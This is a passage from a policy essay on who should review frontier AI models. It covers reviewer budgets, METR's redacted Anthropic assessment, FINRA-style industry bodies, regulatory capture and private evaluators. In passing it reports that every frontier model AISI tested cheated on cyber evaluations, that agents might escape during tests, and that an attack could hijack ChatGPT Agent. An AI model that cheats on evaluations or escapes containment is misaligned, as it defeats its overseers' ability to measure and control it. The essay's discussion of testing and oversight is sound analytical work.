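Frontier developers pay much more than any of these bodies. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, on top of salaries, according to the Wall Street Journal. An American official at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale earns $195,200.

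Paying expert reviewers $1 million a year, as one suggestion has it, would narrow the pay gap but not close it. The American government would probably need a new law or an outside contractor to pay that much, since the president earns $400,000. IFP recommends using existing exceptions to the pay cap for senior researchers and team leaders. A Senate bill would extend until 2035 NIST's special authority to hire critical technical experts, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

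Regulators can attract good people with more than money. AISI hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and a government tester may see unreleased models from several developers, which nobody at a single company can do. But a tester earning $195,200 who hopes to join OpenAI in two years has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want rules on conflicts of interest and careers stable enough that testers don't take the job only as a step towards working for a developer. They would also pay for students' education in return for years of public service, as American intelligence agencies do.

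### A budget for twelve reviews a year

Suppose a new team has to review twelve releases a year and has 30 days for each, the most the June order allows. The team could handle one review at a time only if developers spaced their launches evenly, and they don't. On September 22 alone, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them. If launches come at random, two or more reviews will overlap about a quarter of the time, and three or more about 8%. The team therefore needs enough reviewers to run two reviews at once.

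Two groups of eight people could do the reviews. Another eight would build tests and run the computing, and eight more would handle incident reports, security, legal work and management. Eight of the 32, spread across the groups, would be leading experts paid $1 million a year. The cost of $350,000 per ordinary post is IFP's, and the other costs are invented.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
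|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 24 × $350,000 | $8.4 million |
| Leading experts, with overheads | 8 × $1.2 million | $9.6 million |
| Computing | 12 reviews × $500,000 | $6 million |
| Outside specialists | 12 reviews × $250,000 | $3 million |
| Secure offices and networks | | $2 million |
| Collecting and analysing incident reports | | $1 million |
| Total | | $30 million |

That is $2.5 million per release. The 16 reviewers would spend a little over half their working time on reviews, which would leave some time to monitor products after launch.

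Paying expert salaries instead of ordinary ones adds $6.8 million, or about $570,000 per review. In the earlier worked example, catching one more percentage point of harmful features prevented $600,000 of expected harm per feature. If that example is roughly right, the experts need to improve detection by only about one point to justify their extra pay. A month's delay to every launch costs more than the reviewers do, so legislators who accept the delay have little reason to economise on reviewers.

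The cost of building tests is the least certain figure. AISI's experience suggests that tests become outdated quickly, since OpenAI's models solved its hardest cyber range within months. IFP instead expects evaluation suites to last many years before they need major updates, so its plan puts most of the engineering work at the start. A regulator that planned for tests to last five years would soon have a set that every new model passed.

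The total is twice CAISI's current funding and covers only one of CAISI's jobs, but it is still small for a government. IFP notes that its own $84 million estimate is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet.

### British testers without American models

AISI lost early access to new American models in September 2026, although its staff and budget had not changed. According to a Politico report that Kelly cites, the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI their newest models until American officials had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

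Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior US official who explained the request by saying "because they're American companies" and added that Washington did this with every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives a better reason, that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. A model with its safeguards off is worth stealing, and each institution that holds one is another place it could be stolen from. But AISI had already tested Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch in June, so Washington had recently been content to let it handle such a model.

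Once the models were on sale, AISI could have tested them through an ordinary customer account, but only with their safeguards on. The loss was smaller than it might have been because AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests until about October 1.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times. AISI had no means of contesting the request and would have none if Washington made another. The order of testing matters when reviews are short. If American officials use all 30 days and the developer launches on day 31, a tester who has to wait for them to finish gets no access before the public does. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing that both institutes will test during the same 30 days. The institutes have already assessed Kimi K3 together.

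### The evidence that METR could not publish

METR had a different problem at Anthropic that autumn, where it saw a great deal but could publish little. It was studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If each model helps build the next one faster, outsiders have less time to review each one.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic's rate of improvement from August 12 to October 29. The staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staff numbers. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that this was more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

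In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Readers cannot check this judgment properly because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of progress in algorithms and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, particularly regrets the loss of METR's analysis of bottlenecks, since a bottleneck might stop the acceleration.

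Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. This reason deserves some weight, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the danger that METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the details were commercially sensitive. An outsider can't tell how many of the redactions served each purpose.

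In an earlier report, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

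METR had some protection. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, which an ordinary non-disclosure agreement would not allow. It took no payment from Anthropic. When one team member turned down a job offer from Anthropic, METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work. But Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, and METR could not insist on it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR noted it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

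Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided access to their most capable internal models, and METR stated that no redactions mattered to its conclusions except those it marked in the text. The autumn assessment covered how Anthropic does its research, which a competitor would find more useful.

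The simplest remedy is to give an official with a security clearance the legal right to read the unredacted report. The official could check METR's reasoning and tell the public whether it holds up, without revealing the details. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the information. That might work once, but a regulator with a permanent right of access wouldn't need a political fight over each report.

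### Whether a government can keep pace

Sceptics argue that none of this will help because the technology moves faster than any government, and they have some good evidence. IFP reports that the White House had to improvise a task force when Mythos Preview appeared. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids and hospitals, still had no access to the model weeks later. Nguyen and colleagues observe that expertise is increasingly concentrated in private companies, and that no institution of any kind has yet tested frontier models at scale.

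The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, agrees that the government has been "dangerously behind" but does not think it has to be. Its paper *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* blames a lack of staff, mandate and technical capacity. It argues that a small team of informed analysts could have predicted many trends in AI, such as its growing demand for energy, years in advance.

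The testers' results are better evidence than either side's general claims. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could, about half the time, have taken control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards that year, and in 2026 it found that every frontier model it tested cheated on cyber evaluations.

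CAISI found the two flaws with far fewer people than OpenAI employs. Finding a fault in a finished product takes much less work than building it, and a fresh team doesn't share the builders' assumptions. A government can therefore keep up with the models it is allowed to examine, at least when testing for hacking, because a successful attack is easy to recognise.

Keeping up with what happens inside a company is much harder. When METR added unreleased models to its data, it became more plausible that the rise in Anthropic's pace was a lasting change rather than a single jump. A regulator that watches only public launches would have learned this later. The sceptics are also right that a regulator can't measure slow harms in 30 days, such as a persona's effect on teenagers over a year, although the company can't either.

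### Signs that a regulator is competent

Staff numbers and budgets measure a regulator's resources, but an outsider has to look at its work to judge whether it is competent.

A competent regulator can reproduce a developer's result from the developer's description, and reports when it can't. If a company claims that its model refuses 91.5% of dangerous requests and the regulator measures 70%, either one of them made a mistake or they tested different things. A regulator that only repeats the company's figure can't detect either problem, however large its staff.

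It also finds flaws that the developer missed, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, and it can show that a developer's argument is weak even if the conclusion is right. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report from February on the risks of automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case rested on a survey of how people used the model, and METR thought the sample size, framing and lack of detail in the questions made the answers weak evidence about overall risk.

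METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A reviewer who separates these two questions is more believable than one who always approves or always objects. Five days after the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones.

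Public predictions also help, because outsiders can check them later. AISI expected its hardest cyber range to challenge models for much longer than it did. One miss doesn't make AISI incompetent, since hardly anybody has forecast AI well, and a regulator that makes no predictions can't be proved wrong. But if AISI kept underestimating new models, officials would have reason to add a margin to its next estimate.

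The most direct check is to plant faults. An independent laboratory could train 20 copies of an older model to misbehave in ways known only to the laboratory, and mix them in with the regulator's ordinary work. For instance, one copy of the companion persona might discourage a user from seeing a doctor, but only if the user had mentioned a quarrel with a parent. If the reviewers found 15 of the 20, their true detection rate would probably lie between 51% and 91%. The 52% they needed to break even in the earlier example is barely inside that range. The reviewers should also receive some harmless copies, because otherwise they could catch all 20 faulty ones by rejecting everything.

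## Choosing who should do the judging

The reviewers who found 15 of the 20 planted faults could work for a ministry, an industry body, a private laboratory or a foreign government. The choice of employer affects who funds their work, whether they get access to the next model, and what happens when a company dislikes their report. The table compares five arrangements.

| Judge | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who decides | Who can overrule | How it tends to fail |
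|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New public agency | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The agency, under a statute | Its own staff | The agency | Courts | It takes years to set up, then depends on politicians for money |
| Stronger existing regulators | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | Each regulator in its field | Their staff or a shared laboratory | Each regulator | Courts | Products fall between two regulators |
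| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | The industry | The organisation, with its supervisor's approval | The organisation's staff | The organisation | The supervisor, then courts | Large members shape the rules to suit themselves |
| Licensed private evaluators | The company under review | Government sets goals, evaluators choose methods | The evaluators | The evaluator, or a regulator who reads its report | The licensing authority | Companies pick the most lenient evaluator |
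| Shared testing among governments | Taxpayers in each country | The governments jointly | Whichever institute has access | Each government for its own market | National courts | One government withholds models or favours its own companies |

### A new agency or the existing ones

A new agency could hire people for this work alone and examine every developer's models. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, considers it the cleanest choice but the hardest to get through Congress. Its independence would also be limited, because after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. An agency head who blocked a favoured company's model could lose the job.

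Fees from developers would make the agency less dependent on Congress, but companies usually want something in return. American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and in exchange the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the agency approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. Even so, the study is a reason to be cautious about combining developers' fees with a 30-day limit on reviews.

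Existing regulators understand the harms in their own fields and could start sooner than a new agency. But their fields have gaps and overlaps. Companion chatbots fall outside the FDA's field, while a general-purpose model falls partly within every regulator's. If six regulators examined the same model, its developer would have to answer six sets of questions, and possibly no regulator would test it for hacking. One technical body, such as CAISI, could run the tests for all of them, while each regulator decided about the products in its field.

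### How a FINRA for AI would work

The arrangement that attracted most attention in Washington in 2026 comes from finance, where the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, regulates American brokerage firms. The firms must join and fund it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and fines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves the rules and hears appeals, which can then go to a federal court. Congress has set up similar organisations for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

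Thomas proposed such a body for AI in April, and Google adopted the structure in a policy framework in June. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay supporting it. He wants a board of independent technical experts to review models. The industry would fund the board, and the national laboratories would help design the tests. As Nguyen and colleagues describe Google's proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had proved effective, no developer could release a frontier model in the United States without it.

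Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. His regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and Silicon Valley would have a say in its safety standards. The article, which Claims Journal carried, did not specify what the regulator would test, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. The SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising self-regulatory organisations, but it is an odd choice because, as Thomas points out, it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

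The idea appeals to people who disagree about much else. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, usually bitter rivals, both praised Hassabis's plan. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists Senator Dave McCormick as a supporter and describes the model as a middle way between free markets and direct government control.

Thomas gives the most detailed proposal. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas wants independent governors to have a similar majority. Member companies would elect the industry governors jointly instead of each getting a seat, which would make it harder for one company to push through rules that mainly hurt its rivals. Independent governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

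A candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. Thomas expects this to produce people whom companies respect, but it also gives companies a veto. On a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block anyone they feared. After a few rounds of appointments, the independent majority might consist entirely of people whom the industry governors had never found worrying. The supervisor could reduce this risk if it were allowed to fill any seat left empty for more than a few months.

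The money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, and they would pass the cost on to their customers. If customers spent $400 billion a year on AI computing (an invented figure), a levy of 0.02% would raise $80 million. No developer could punish the organisation by withholding money. The largest developers would still bear much of the cost, because they use so much computing.

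Thomas also expects an industry body to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. The supervisor could therefore ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. For example, if agents kept escaping during tests and the body had no rule on containment, the supervisor could ask for one by March and impose its own in April. Companies would generally prefer to write the rule themselves, so the threat should often be enough to make them do it.

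Each model would have to pass the organisation's safety tests before its developer could deploy it, even internally. This is approval regulation by a private body. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The organisation would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing. Large fines and the suspension of released models would be left to the supervisor, which Thomas would build out of part of CAISI.

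Membership would start at 10^26 training operations, so the start-up behind the companion persona wouldn't be a member. Even if it were, the rules would deal with catastrophes rather than features like that persona.

Thomas admits that Congress could give a public agency the same advantages by letting it pay $1 million salaries, collect a levy and make rules quickly. But Thomas argues that Congress has never given a direct regulator all three, though it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organisations. This is a good argument about what Congress is likely to pass, but it doesn't show that a private body would judge models better.

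### The comparison with credit-rating agencies

Nguyen and colleagues think a body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable, but they raise five problems that its supporters have not solved. It would need independence from the companies that fund it. Some of its findings would be national security secrets, unlike those of brokerage inspections. It would need legitimacy with allied governments and with a public that also worries about jobs, privacy and inequality. It would need staff able to test models and guaranteed access to those models. And it would have to set passing standards without a settled way to measure what frontier models can do.

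As an example of the problem of independence, they cite the agencies that rated mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. The bank that created a bond chose the agency and paid for the rating. According to the official American inquiry into the crisis, Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received that rating that year.

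The comparison is only partly fair to Thomas's design. A bank that disliked one agency's opinion could take its next bond to another, but a developer would have no alternative to a single compulsory organisation. Governors may still come to share the industry's point of view. Nguyen and colleagues also warn of "composition drift", in which the outside interests of the public governors change until the board no longer puts the public first.

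Nguyen and colleagues would therefore divide the work according to who pays for it. Only money from outside the industry would fund the definition of "safe", so that developers wouldn't pay for setting the standard they have to meet. Companies could pay for testing equipment shared by all evaluators. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations, for example a defence research organisation such as RAND together with a civil rights group. Nguyen and colleagues would also write the companies' funding into their proposed long-term access agreements, so that companies couldn't quietly withdraw the money or the access. But someone has to find the outside money, and Congress has so far given CAISI very little.

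Some conservatives object that such bodies are unaccountable. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls an earlier Examiner article that called them an "administrative state inside the administrative state". The 2026 article nevertheless concludes that one may suit AI, which develops faster than federal agencies can make rules. The objection is weaker if a supervisor can change the body's rules and a court can hear appeals, but the version that companies began to build in the autumn lacks both safeguards.

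### From a federal plan to a private one

In August the administration circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had doubts about the plan. In a call with President Trump, he argued that anyone appointed to the body should share the president's light-touch approach, but he did not ask for the plan to be withdrawn. By early September the White House was considering two models, and industry would have run either one, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*.

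The order then stalled. Li Jia of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, summarising a later report by The Information, writes that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027.

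The authority would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies based it on FINRA but that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. The SEC oversees FINRA, but this authority would operate without government oversight, so it would not be a self-regulatory organisation in the usual sense. If its three founders agreed on a weak rule, no supervisor could replace that rule.

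Li adds that the authority probably won't assess Meta or most developers of open models at first. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry, with the largest companies deciding which models count as "frontier" and what testing they need. The working group has discussed possible scientific advisers, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, though it has not formally approached everyone on its list. METR's reports are useful because it does not depend on the companies it examines. If its founder advised a body that those companies run, readers would have more reason to doubt that independence.

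On September 29 the president and the heads or representatives of six companies signed a two-page accord. It says each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee that oversees the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, cites reports that Zuckerberg drafted the accord and adds that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

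An external auditor is a real improvement on having none, but a company that chooses its own auditor and reports only to its own board is in much the same position as a bank that chooses its own rating agency.

A few days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. As a former SEC chair, Clayton has experience supervising FINRA. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. The charter it adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should deal with AI.

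Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers at its first meeting and discussed no new laws or rules. The task force is concentrating on what current law allows, according to Gold (2026) in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*. Clayton told CNBC on October 20 that recommendations would come soon but did not promise a date. Of the three committees, the one on enforcement and accountability is the most likely to take an interest in companion chatbots, because Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson leads it.

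The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicts that Clayton will implicitly allow the companies to regulate themselves, and will then consider whether the government needs a legal power to overrule them. It points out that a few large firms can't easily dominate FINRA, which has thousands of members, whereas an AI body might start with six. The article suggests adding hospitals, banks and public interest groups as a separate class of members, who could complain publicly or to a government overseer when the body ignored them. Their complaints would expose a bad decision, but the overseer could reverse it only with powers that Congress has not yet granted.

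### How regulators come to serve the industry

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of it in 1971. A company with billions of dollars at stake follows every decision a regulator makes, while each member of the public loses too little to do the same. The company also has most of the information, and it offers many of the jobs that the regulator's staff might want next. If it can also influence who is appointed to the regulator, it has less need to persuade anyone afterwards.

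FINRA's record does not show whether a private body is easier to capture than a public one. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had once sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. Its inspectors visited his brokerage for years without discovering the fraud. The SEC, a public agency, missed it too. Its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never properly checked whether his trades took place. Both regulators trusted a respected man's account of his own business, and AI reviewers risk doing the same when they rely on a developer's test results.

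The evidence on staff who later join the industry is also mixed. In a 2015 study, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that, on the whole, SEC lawyers who left for private law firms had pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them. An AI reviewer's work is more like an examiner's, because it offers few chances to impress a future employer by winning in public.

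Requiring reviewers to wait before joining a company they have assessed would address favouritism directly, though it would make hiring harder. Other remedies would make favouritism easier to see. Two reviewers from different teams could sign each decision, and the regulator could publish its reasons, along with any staff advice it rejected.

### Private evaluators and regulatory markets

In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments create a market in regulation, an idea they developed further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete on price and method. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licences of those that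 fail.

For the companion persona, the government might require that no more than one in 10,000 replies to suicidal teenagers be dangerous. One private regulator might test this with actors playing teenagers, another with simulated teenagers, and a third by monitoring real conversations in a small trial. Officials would not need to know in advance which method was best. Private regulators could also pay private-sector salaries, which would help with the shortage of experts.

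Supporters of independent verification organisations want something similar, usually as a voluntary scheme. Under California's Senate Bill 813, as its sponsor proposed it in 2025, a developer certified by an approved private body would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. This would have given developers equally strong reasons to get a certificate and to seek it from the most lenient body. Cato Institute (2026) describes a combination of private testing and self-regulation, in which accredited evaluators would test frontier models before deployment and monitor them afterwards.

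Competition among evaluators may not improve their work, because a developer that must buy an evaluation may only want a pass. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies' corporate ratings rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default.

A company can gain from shopping around for evaluators even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a feature has a dangerous fault, and each evaluator independently has an 80% chance of finding it. A company that can use only one evaluator gets a clean report 20% of the time. If it can secretly hire three and submit the best report, it gets a clean one about 49% of the time. A regulator can prevent this by making companies register each evaluation before it starts and submit all the results.

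Paid assessors can also fail by checking only what the company shows them. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French breast implant maker, and gave notice of its inspections. In 2010 French officials discovered that the company had been filling implants with industrial silicone, which it hid before inspectors arrived. An AI company could similarly give evaluators a better-behaved version than the one it planned to sell, so evaluators should sample the live product.

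The best evidence that better rules can help comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show exactly how much each contributed.

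An AI regulator could copy the system. Developers would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign an evaluator to each release, and a second evaluator would repeat some of the tests on the same version. But companies may resist it because it works. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to rate complex bonds, but the final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

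A market in evaluation doesn't remove the need for a competent government either, because officials who can't recognise a bad evaluation can't tell which licences to withdraw.

### Testing shared among governments

Governments could also divide the work among themselves. Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and others formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In an early exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model from Meta and found that small differences in method changed the results. Governments therefore need to test in the same way before they can rely on each other's figures. In December 2025 the network changed its name to refer to measurement, evaluation and science instead of safety.

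Google's framework goes further with a long-term proposal for each country to test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. Thomas regards this as the lasting solution to the problem of foreign models. A developer would go through one review instead of twenty, and fewer institutions would hold copies of a model that spies want to steal.

The proposal also asks each government to judge companies it wants to succeed. American officials hope the world will adopt American models, and Chinese officials hope the same for theirs. If every country had to accept every other country's approval, a developer that could choose its legal home would have a reason to move to the least demanding country. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would only be accepting other governments' decisions.

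Regulators can avoid much of this by accepting another country's test results but not its decisions. The FDA has accepted inspections of drug factories by every EU country's authorities since 2019, after checking each authority's competence, but it still decides which drugs Americans may buy. Britain could likewise accept CAISI's measurement of how well a model attacks networks and make its own decision about release. Countries may also reasonably reach different decisions about a companion persona, since they disagree about how much freedom a 15-year-old should have.

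Such recognition lasts only as long as regulators trust each other. After the 737 MAX crashes, European officials reviewed the aircraft themselves instead of relying on the FAA's review. In AI, AISI lost early access to new American models within weeks when the White House objected. A treaty could give the institutes a right to test at the same time. Nguyen and colleagues propose reserving seats for allied governments in any American body. On September 22, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, but the call does not commit any of them to hand over a model.

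### Different judges for different products

Reviewers of a model that can break into well-defended networks need security clearances and a secure place to work. A government body should test the model and decide whether to withhold it from release, and a judge should be able to overrule that decision quickly. Developers know more than officials about containing agents or ranking jailbreaks by severity, so an industry organisation could sensibly draft the rules on those subjects. It should not have final approval of them, because its members save money when the rules are weak, while everyone else is exposed to the risk.

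A body run by companies that sell access to closed models is poorly suited to regulating open-weight models, because those companies would gain if the rules kept a free alternative off the market. Thomas would have the government supervisor write the rules for open models and keep a register of those that had passed tests at public expense, which seems right.

An industry organisation for frontier developers would be a poor judge of the companion persona, because some of its members profit when teenagers keep talking to their chatbots. A consumer or health regulator with child psychologists on its staff would be better. It could assign a licensed evaluator to test the persona's replies about suicide, pay for the work from the common fund, and decide for itself whether the results justified a staged release. Judging an image editor takes less expertise, since any competent laboratory can test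 its safeguards.

A persona built on a rented frontier model needs two groups of judges. Cyber testers can check whether the model could attack a power grid, while psychologists check whether the persona is safe for lonely teenagers, and neither group needs the other's expertise. Each should be able to block what falls within its field, but not to give permission on the other's behalf. The start-up would then need the psychologists' approval before Monday, even if the government had cleared the underlying model months earlier.
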